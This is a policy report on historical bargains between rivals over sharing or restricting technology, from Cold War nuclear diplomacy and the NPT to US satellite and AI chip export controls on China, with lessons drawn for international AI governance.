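Events after the Cold War are more direct evidence on whether a rival should make concessions to escape sanctions. Russia had dropped most of its emigration restrictions by the early 1990s. American presidents suspended the penalties for those restrictions each year, but Congress did not permanently exempt Russia until 2012. A Chinese official deciding whether to accept inspections in return for chips might reasonably ask who in Washington can promise that the controls will end.

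State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms, while the Carter and Reagan administrations tightened them in response to Soviet behaviour. CoCom's other members disliked political conditions on trade and refused to let CoCom be used for political ends. Controls that depend on allies are therefore harder to use in bargaining, because the allies joined for a different purpose.

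### The Baruch Plan

The first American offer to share power was also the largest. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock.

The difficulty was the order of the steps. Under the American plan, controls had to be working before the United States gave up its bombs, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland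 abstaining, but it was never put into effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

One study that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Another puts more weight on growing hostility, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Even with a perfectly fair order of steps, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. Stalin may also have wanted a bomb whatever the terms, since his programme was well under way and his spies had already supplied much of the design.

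### Locks for nuclear weapons

Washington told Moscow about permissive action links, nuclear locks that open only with the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally might otherwise have been able to use one. Washington wanted Moscow to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war neither government wanted. In December 1962 the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech.

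The United States disclosed the principle of the locks but left out details that might have helped someone defeat one. The Soviets could benefit without trusting the Americans because Soviet engineers could judge the idea for themselves. Soviet weapons later had their own locks, although it is unclear how much the American information contributed to them.

This method has limits. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which finds that a general description is not enough for more complex safety technology. Experts from both sides have to work closely together, which risks exposing secrets about the weapons and so requires much more trust. AI safety methods that anyone can use after reading a paper resemble the simple locks, while those that have to be fitted to the internal workings of a secret model are closer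 to the more complex technology.

### Sharing missile defence

Reagan wanted to build defences that could stop nuclear missiles, through a programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet leaders feared that a country protected from retaliation could strike first, so Reagan promised to share the technology. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had already made the offer before he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October 1986, and Gorbachev did not find it credible.

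At Reykjavik, Gorbachev again rejected the idea. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* quotes him as saying, "I don't believe you're going to share it." As evidence, he told Reagan that the United States would not even share oil equipment, automatic machine tools or machinery for dairies. This was a fair point, because Washington was then trying to tighten CoCom.

The timing made the commitment problem extreme. Moscow would have had to accept American testing immediately, in return for technology that did not yet exist and that a later president would have had to hand over.

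The summit ended without a deal because the two leaders disagreed about testing. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, the last American offer was for both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it allowed. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet records show that he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research by 30 October. By then, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to overwhelm Reagan's White House.

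In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on a settlement over missile defence before he would agree on intermediate-range missiles, and the INF Treaty was signed in December. Supporters of restriction can argue that fear of American technology led him to negotiate, and his large offers at Reykjavik fit that account. But the treaty became possible only after he stopped treating the American missile defence programme as an obstacle, and the US promise to share the technology played no visible part.

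### Paying to dismantle weapons

As the Soviet Union was breaking up in late 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to set aside up to $400 million to secure and destroy its weapons. Most of the help came as equipment and contractors' services, such as machines for cutting up missiles and bombers, and American officials had the right to check how the recipients used it. Each government could see the other doing its part as the equipment arrived and missiles were destroyed.

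By the early 2010s the programme's official count included more than 7,600 deactivated strategic warheads, about 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles, nearly 500 destroyed silos, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. Deactivated warheads had been removed from their missiles or bombers but not necessarily dismantled. The total also overstates what the money achieved, since Russia had agreed to many of these cuts in arms treaties and would have made some anyway.

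Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013. By then it could pay for the work itself and had become less willing to give Americans access to sensitive sites. The programme is strong evidence that practical help can make an existing agreement easier to carry out. It is weaker evidence about how such help would work with a confident rival, because in the 1990s Russia was poor, worried about losing control of its own weapons and no longer trying to outcompete the United States.

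### Why Moscow believed some offers

Moscow accepted offers when it received something useful early and could judge it for itself. It could test whether a computer or a machine for cutting up missiles worked, and the locks required no trust. The Baruch Plan and the offer to share missile defence required Moscow to accept American superiority first and wait for the reward.

The offers Moscow accepted were also much smaller, so it is unclear whether it would have believed a large offer delivered in stages. The two offers it rejected both concerned technology that could decide a war, where a broken promise would have done the most damage. If advanced AI has similar military importance, Beijing would probably distrust a promise to share it after an American victory, as Gorbachev distrusted Reagan's offer, particularly while Washington refuses to sell China its best chips.

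The agreements that most constrained the two arsenals involved no sharing of technology. In SALT and the INF Treaty, each side limited its weapons in return for limits on the other's, and each could check that the other complied. Moscow could accept these limits without believing that Washington was generous, as long as it believed it would notice any cheating in time.

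## Civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up weapons

While the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to mutual limits on their own nuclear weapons, they offered countries without such weapons civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build them. Most countries eventually accepted. Some proposals for AI, such as Chips for Peace, copy this bargain. The nuclear bargain involved restrictions as well as sharing, and the two superpowers enforced the restrictions together.

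### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

President Eisenhower set out the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and generating electricity. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also warned his American counterpart in 1954 that power reactors would spread the material for bombs.

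Molotov had a point. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to a few percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent, but NTI points out that the same technologies can produce both. Reactors also create plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel. Bernstein and Gerami (2012), in *Proliferation Risks of Civilian Nuclear Power Programs*, consider power plants themselves a fairly low risk and worry more about the material, technology and expertise involved in making and processing the fuel.

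Eisenhower's uranium bank achieved little. Instead, the United States supplied reactors, fuel and training directly to friendly countries, and the Soviet Union did the same for its allies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not divert it to military use.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its first four articles contain most of the bargain:

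- Article I: countries with nuclear weapons promise not to give them to anyone or help other countries make them.
- Article II: the other members promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: those other members accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material, and no member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without the bomb unless safeguards apply.
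- Article IV: every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to exchange equipment, materials and know-how as fully as possible.

Only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as nuclear powers, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In Article VI, all members also promised to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament. Many countries without the bomb regard that promise as part of what they were offered in return for giving up weapons, and complain that the nuclear powers have not kept it.

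In this report's terms, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises benefit-sharing, and Article I forbids an extreme form of power-sharing. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are hard to place in either category, because a country can claim a right to them under Article IV and then use them to make bomb material. Iran has cited Article IV to defend its enrichment programme.

Safeguards work like an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure it, fit seals and cameras, and check the records for gaps. They can't stop a government from taking material for a bomb, but they can warn other governments in time for them to act. At first, inspectors mostly checked declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a large secret enrichment effort in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries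 that accept it.

### India's test and the suppliers' response

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers did not insist on inspections. India then built a reprocessing plant, extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. India, which had never joined the NPT, called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise.

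Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India in 1976, but by then India had the reactor, the plutonium and the trained engineers. India had its own reasons to want a bomb. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear weapon two years later. Canadian help probably made the Indian bomb quicker and cheaper to build, but whether that help made India want one is much less clear.

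The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven countries, including both superpowers, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on a list of items they would export only under safeguards. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) describes how the rules tightened. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. The United States also opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. In each case it at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or strengthening the safeguards.

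Suppliers have often put strategy ahead of these rules. In 2005 Washington agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactor parts to India, which still had not joined the NPT, partly to counter China's growing power. Fuhrmann, in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), finds that suppliers typically favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian help, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to, so a lot of nuclear aid was not given in exchange for restraint.

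### Whether civilian help leads to weapons

Critics of benefit-sharing can cite research suggesting that even harmless-looking nuclear aid helps weapons spread. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help such as training scientists.

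The 2008 study, an earlier version of this work, estimates the size of the effect after allowing for wealth, industry and security threats. Each extra agreement raised a country's hazard of starting a weapons programme, roughly its chance of starting one in a given year, by an estimated 11 or 12 percent, depending on which of two lists of programmes Fuhrmann used. It raised the hazard of getting a bomb by an estimated 8 to 12 percent.

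Argentina, for example, had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when its weapons programme began. Fuhrmann reports that its hazard was 88 percent higher in 1978, which adds 11 percent for each of the eight extra agreements. In this kind of model the increases compound, so the figure should be about 130 percent. A long-standing rivalry with another country raised the hazard far more, by roughly 750 to 870 percent, or about as much as 20 extra agreements.

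These results may partly reflect reverse causation. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements, and Fuhrmann finds that countries pursuing weapons received more help. His estimates cover the years before a weapons programme officially starts, but governments may privately want a bomb long before then.

Matthew Kroenig (2009) found the danger in a much narrower set of transfers, which he called sensitive assistance: helping a state design a weapon, supplying it with significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or helping it build enrichment or reprocessing plants. France, for instance, helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The Soviet Union helped China with an enrichment plant before the two fell out and Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested a bomb in 1964.

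When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure to his own analysis, countries that had received sensitive assistance had about six to eight times the hazard of getting a bomb, but were not consistently more likely to start a weapons programme. This is plausible, because an enrichment plant removes one of the hardest technical steps but doesn't create a new security threat. Ordinary agreements still had an effect, so a few sensitive deals don't explain all of Fuhrmann's results.

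Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) challenged Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Fuhrmann replied. Researchers then studied other kinds of help. Gartzke and Kroenig note that Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined a supplier the earlier studies had left out, the IAEA, which gives poorer members training and equipment for uses from cancer treatment to nuclear power. Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

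Miller instead asked whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. His main dataset covers each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. He counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
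| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The first row's apparent support for Fuhrmann rests on only four weapons programmes that started in countries with an energy programme. When Miller controls for wealth and industry, an energy programme raises the odds of seeking a bomb by about 40 percent, but the estimate is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity raises the odds roughly sevenfold. When Miller counts only reactors already in operation, the yearly chance of seeking a bomb is slightly lower with an energy programme (0.17 percent) than without one (0.25 percent), but the lower figure reflects a single country, Argentina.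 With so few cases, the data can rule out a very strong effect but not a modest one.

The two studies also contradict each other less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted agreements, and more than 20 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power without starting to build a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, like the one Canada gave India. Civilian know-how could make a bomb somewhat easier to build even if power stations help little.

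Miller thinks energy programmes also create political obstacles to building a bomb, such as attention from foreign intelligence agencies, which can watch a country's reactors, scientists and purchases abroad. Countries that wanted secrecy often did without nuclear power stations. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq would depend critically on getting a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely without outsiders noticing.

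But more attention did not make American intelligence much more accurate. About a third of assessments were right whether or not the country had an energy programme, and when it had one, the errors were mostly overestimates. Overestimating helps catch a secret bomb programme, but it can be dangerous between rivals, as it was when the US Air Force exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles.

### The threat of cutting off supplies

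The other obstacle is that a country with an energy programme has something to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963, officials in the programme had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium from the United States made more financial sense. The US government kept the price of that fuel low to encourage countries to choose this kind of reactor, which came with American inspections. Sweden became dependent on American technology, which was one of several reasons it gave up the idea of a bomb.

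Sweden's case is a good precedent for Jensen Huang's argument that selling chips to China would create influence. But reactor fuel has to be replaced, while chips keep working for years after a cutoff. Sweden was also friendly to the United States and was only considering a weapons programme.

Taiwan and South Korea had already started weapons programmes when the United States threatened to cut off their nuclear supplies in the 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept the American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up its plans for a reprocessing plant. Both weapons programmes ended in the late 1970s. Japan never had a weapons programme, and Miller thinks the risk to its nuclear industry was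 one of several reasons.

The United States protected all three militarily or was friendly with them, so these are easy cases, as Miller acknowledges. Taiwan and South Korea also risked losing American protection, which probably mattered to them at least as much as fuel.

The threat of sanctions failed in other countries. India and Pakistan faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, but Washington waived them when other interests came first. The sanctions on South Africa were also a response to apartheid, so its leaders thought that ending their weapons programme would not get the sanctions lifted. They therefore had little reason to comply. France got the bomb in 1960 without facing a threat of sanctions.

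An earlier article by Miller, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that counting such failures is misleading. Using data from 1950 to 2000, it finds that sanctions since the late 1970s rarely stopped existing weapons programmes, but the threat of sanctions seems to have deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose, so the sanctions Washington imposed look ineffective.

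In all these cases, Washington could threaten to cut off supplies only because it had already shared the technology. The threat worked best before a country had committed to building a bomb.

The United States has also used access to its technology to obtain promises that go beyond the NPT. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes agreements in which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan gave up the right to make nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. American officials called this the "gold standard", but one of them soon distanced herself from the term because it made other agreements look inadequate.

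The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea is the closest thing to a test of this bargain with an enemy. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors. The reactors fell far behind schedule, and a US-led consortium did not start major construction until 2002. That year the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. The deal had restrained the plutonium programme for about eight years, but it did not survive the delays and the secret work. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

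### How the superpowers restricted everyone else

H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for historians and security scholars, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for reasons of their own. This makes the usual account of the NPT too simple, in its view, because that account describes only an exchange in which nuclear powers offered technology and a promise to disarm for other countries' restraint. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman developed the idea of superpower collusion in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), which compares the two countries to firms that agree not to compete in ways that would hurt them both.

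Suppose that arming an ally with nuclear weapons benefits a superpower by 2 and harms its rival by 3. If both superpowers do it, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. So each has a reason to hold back its own allies as long as the other does the same, but each is also tempted to cheat. Inspections help prevent cheating because they let each superpower check what the other's allies are doing.

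The negotiations fit this account. In the early 1960s Washington proposed a NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would have helped run. Moscow strongly objected. Washington dropped the plan, and Moscow accepted that American weapons could stay in West Germany under American control. In August 1967, in the middle of the Vietnam War, the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty, with the article on inspections still blank. Miller notes that the Soviet Union also used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its own allies' nuclear programmes.

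The United States and the Soviet Union later cooperated on individual cases too. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the US government, American intelligence confirmed the finding, and South Africa abandoned the site under Western pressure. South Africa went on to build several bombs but never openly tested one.

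The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the strongest case so far of rivals cooperating through restriction. However, the United States and the Soviet Union were restricting third countries, and neither had to accept being weaker than the other. The treaty may also have made it easier for them to agree on limits to their own weapons. On the day it opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the two governments would begin the talks that became SALT. Better relations could explain both the treaty and the talks, so it is hard to say whether one led to the other.

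CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* predicts that growing US competition with Russia and China will hinder joint work against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the original bargain survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s, so rivalry alone would not necessarily end it.

### What transfers to AI

Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and uranium enriched to 4 percent cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Nobody has a similar measurement that separates civilian AI from military AI. One of the studies reviewed by Hatz concludes that making permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to tell apart is crucial for any future verification. Inspectors could measure how much compute a developer used to estimate roughly how capable a model may be, but they would learn little about its purpose.

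Supplies are in some ways easier to control for AI than for nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect. Published model weights are even harder to control, and Hatz notes that they have no direct nuclear equivalent. AI also differs in that private companies lead its development and no disaster like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face a common danger.

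The biggest difference is that most of the countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons had never seriously pursued them, whereas China already builds frontier models. Offering China medical AI if it stops would be like offering the Soviet Union power stations in return for its missiles, which nobody tried. China also doesn't rely on the United States for protection, as Taiwan and South Korea did, so Miller's findings suggest that threatening to cut it off would achieve little.

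The bargain fits third countries much better. Suppliers did best when they sold reactor fuel and kept the means of making it. The nearest equivalent in AI is to offer access to a model while keeping the weights and most of the chips. A country without a frontier programme might agree not to start one in return for that access. It would worry about losing access later, as Sweden and Taiwan had reason to. Washington would still have to guard against distillation.

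But a similar bargain over AI would depend on China. Nearly all the major nuclear exporters eventually followed the same rules, so a country that the United States refused could not easily buy elsewhere. Today, a country refused American AI could download a Chinese open-weight model. To prevent this, the United States and China would have to collude as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear technology, and both would have to want fewer countries to have frontier AI.

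The United States and China might agree to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens, away from terrorists and unstable governments. A broader agreement to restrict AI would cost them more than the NPT cost the superpowers, because neither Washington nor Moscow made money by spreading nuclear weapons. American and Chinese companies compete to sell AI around the world, and free models are one of China's best ways of winning users. Beijing would probably want something in return for giving up free models, and access to American chips is an obvious candidate.

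## US technology controls on China, from satellites to AI chips

The United States has restricted China's access to space technology since the late 1990s, but its access to AI chips only since 2022. The space controls therefore provide decades of evidence about how such restrictions affect both a rival's industry and relations between the two governments.

### Satellites and the space station

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-made commercial satellites. The Challenger disaster had left satellite companies short of rockets, and China charged less than Western launch firms. The first launch took place in 1990.

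Washington also used the launches to bargain over missiles. In 1993 it imposed sanctions that held up satellite exports, because Chinese companies had shipped missile parts to Pakistan. It lifted the sanctions the next year, after China promised not to export missiles of that class. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and Washington agreed to start processing launch licences again. Within a year the United States accused a Chinese company of supplying Pakistan and imposed new sanctions, and the launches never resumed. China did publish rules on missile exports in 2002. Access to American satellites seems to have persuaded China to make real promises on missile exports, but the two governments could not agree on whether China was keeping them.

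By then a scandal had made it politically damaging to support the launches. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after lift-off, and Loral engineers helped to investigate. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had given China information that could make its missiles more reliable. Scholars at Stanford thought the Cox Report overstated its case, but both companies later paid large settlements. In October 1998, before the public version of the report came out in May 1999, Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites to the munitions list, so exporting one required the same kind of licence as exporting a weapon. Because the rule also covered American parts in foreign satellites, it closed most of the world market to Chinese rockets.

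Critics say the law hurt American manufacturers more than China. By one widely quoted count, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008. By another, it fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The figures probably differ because some counts were based on orders and others on revenue. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a good year, so a few contracts can change the share substantially. The telecommunications crash of 2000 and several mergers among European manufacturers also came at about the same time as the law. On a broader measure that includes government satellites, American companies still earned more than half of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 2012.

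The law created a market for satellites without American parts. A French-led manufacturer sold several that China launched in the 2000s, until American officials found that some of them contained American components. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list but kept the ban on sending them to China.

The Wolf Amendment of 2011 restricts cooperation itself. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress allows it. Later versions also permit work that the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, as posing no security risk. Congress's auditors found that the science office broke the law within months of its passage by spending about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials. Exceptions have been narrow. In 2021, for example, NASA and its Chinese counterpart exchanged data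 on the orbits of their Mars probes to reduce the risk of a collision.

China would probably have built its own space station even without US exclusion. Beijing approved the programme that led to it in 1992, six years before satellites went on the munitions list and 19 years before the Wolf Amendment. The United States had also kept China out of the International Space Station long before that amendment. The Chinese station, finished in 2022, is therefore weak evidence that exclusion backfires, though people often cite it as proof. But the United States did lose a joint project that would have given both countries a reason to avoid a breakdown in relations.

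### Chip controls from 2022 to the diffusion rule

In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The previous aim was to stay a couple of generations ahead. A rule issued on 7 October 2022 applied the new aim to AI.

The US rule required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training AI, exceeded both. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from working for advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the US was always targeting AI and restricted chips as a means to that end. The paper says that training OpenAI's GPT-4 required about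 25,000 chips, and cites expert estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030.

Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data slowly enough to stay under the limit on data exchange. DeepSeek later trained a leading model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange test and judged chips by their processing power and their processing power per unit of area, which brought both chips under the controls. Exporters now also needed licences for dozens of other countries, and for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the Bureau also blacklisted 13 Chinese chip developers and subsidiaries, so that foreign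 factories needed permission to make chips for them. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

The Biden administration's last rule, in January 2025, tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. This "diffusion rule" gave close allies nearly free access, set limits for most other countries and kept the ban on China. It also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the intended bargain, in which countries willing to meet security conditions would get large clusters of chips.

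The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, most of which was due to take effect two days later. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners. But the rule had also restated older restrictions, and its withdrawal left companies unsure whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms still needed licences. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these subsidiaries had always needed licences and still did. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* notes that this guidance did not require data centres already running the chips to switch them off.

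### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. It was slow at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them. The Trump administration required a licence for it in April 2025, which stopped sales, and reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip.

The H200 is a much stronger chip, about one generation behind Nvidia's best. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials, who had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, would now judge each application on its merits. As Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains, exporters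 had to certify that American customers had enough chips, send the chips to an independent American laboratory for testing, and check who would use them, including remotely. The testing also brought the chips into the United States, where the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The rule capped shipments to China at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that sales at the cap would make China's total processing power in 2026 more than 250 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. It also expressed doubt that anyone could keep the chips away from military users.

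Sales fell far short of the cap. Washington granted licences in May 2026, but in the second quarter H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that licensed sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, compared with the three million in the Council on Foreign Relations' warning. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

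The first six months brought neither the flood of chips that opponents feared nor the $50 billion market that Huang had described. The rise in the autumn suggests that some Chinese companies still wanted American chips when both governments let them buy.

### The remote-access rule and the bills in Congress

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia, and for years this was mostly legal. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to stop it, written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), justifies it on the grounds that rented computing power could train models for weapons design, spying and cyberattacks.

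The licence requirement applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The 25,000 chips that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, were mostly A100s, which score about 5,000 each, or 125 million in total. The limit is about a tenth of that. A small Chinese company can still rent a useful number of chips, but a leading laboratory can't rent enough to train a frontier model.

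Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. The rule formally cancels the diffusion rule, including the licences for model weights, months after the government used a separate order to control two of Anthropic's models.

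Congress wants to go further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released an annual defence bill with three sets of chip measures, which Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe:

- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips, and sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, would be illegal for 18 months.
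- Companies would have to track their chips to combat smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would push allies to stop selling China several kinds of chipmaking equipment that they may still export.

The House could vote within days. A president can suspend a Commerce Department rule as part of a deal, as Trump did with the H20, but would need Congress to lift a statutory ban early. Beijing might find a statutory ban more predictable. It might also find American offers to relax the ban harder to believe, as Moscow did with American offers after the Jackson–Vanik amendment.

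The measures have opponents at home and among allies. Roll Call reports that an industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google warned in September that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected to the equipment bill on behalf of ASML. Both have money at stake, but the Dutch objection also matters because chip controls need allied governments to enforce them, as the Western embargo on the Soviet Union did, and a threat to punish those governments could weaken their cooperation.

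### How far the controls have held China back

Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that five American companies own about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates a ratio of about 6 to 1 between all the computing power installed in the United States and all that is available to Chinese firms, including capacity they rent abroad. Computing power that Chinese firms use but don't own probably accounts for much of the difference between the two estimates.

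China's own chip production falls far short of filling the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's 2027 output to provide only 2 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's, down from 5 percent in 2025, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes four million AI chips that year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, Feith calculates from public roadmaps that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

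All three sources favour tight controls. Chinese state media are more upbeat but do not contradict these sources on the main point. The Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that capacity at SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, grew by about 10 percent in a year. That figure covers all chips, most of them far simpler than AI processors. The article also quotes the commentator Xiang Ligang, who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck. American pressure has kept those machines out of China since 2019.

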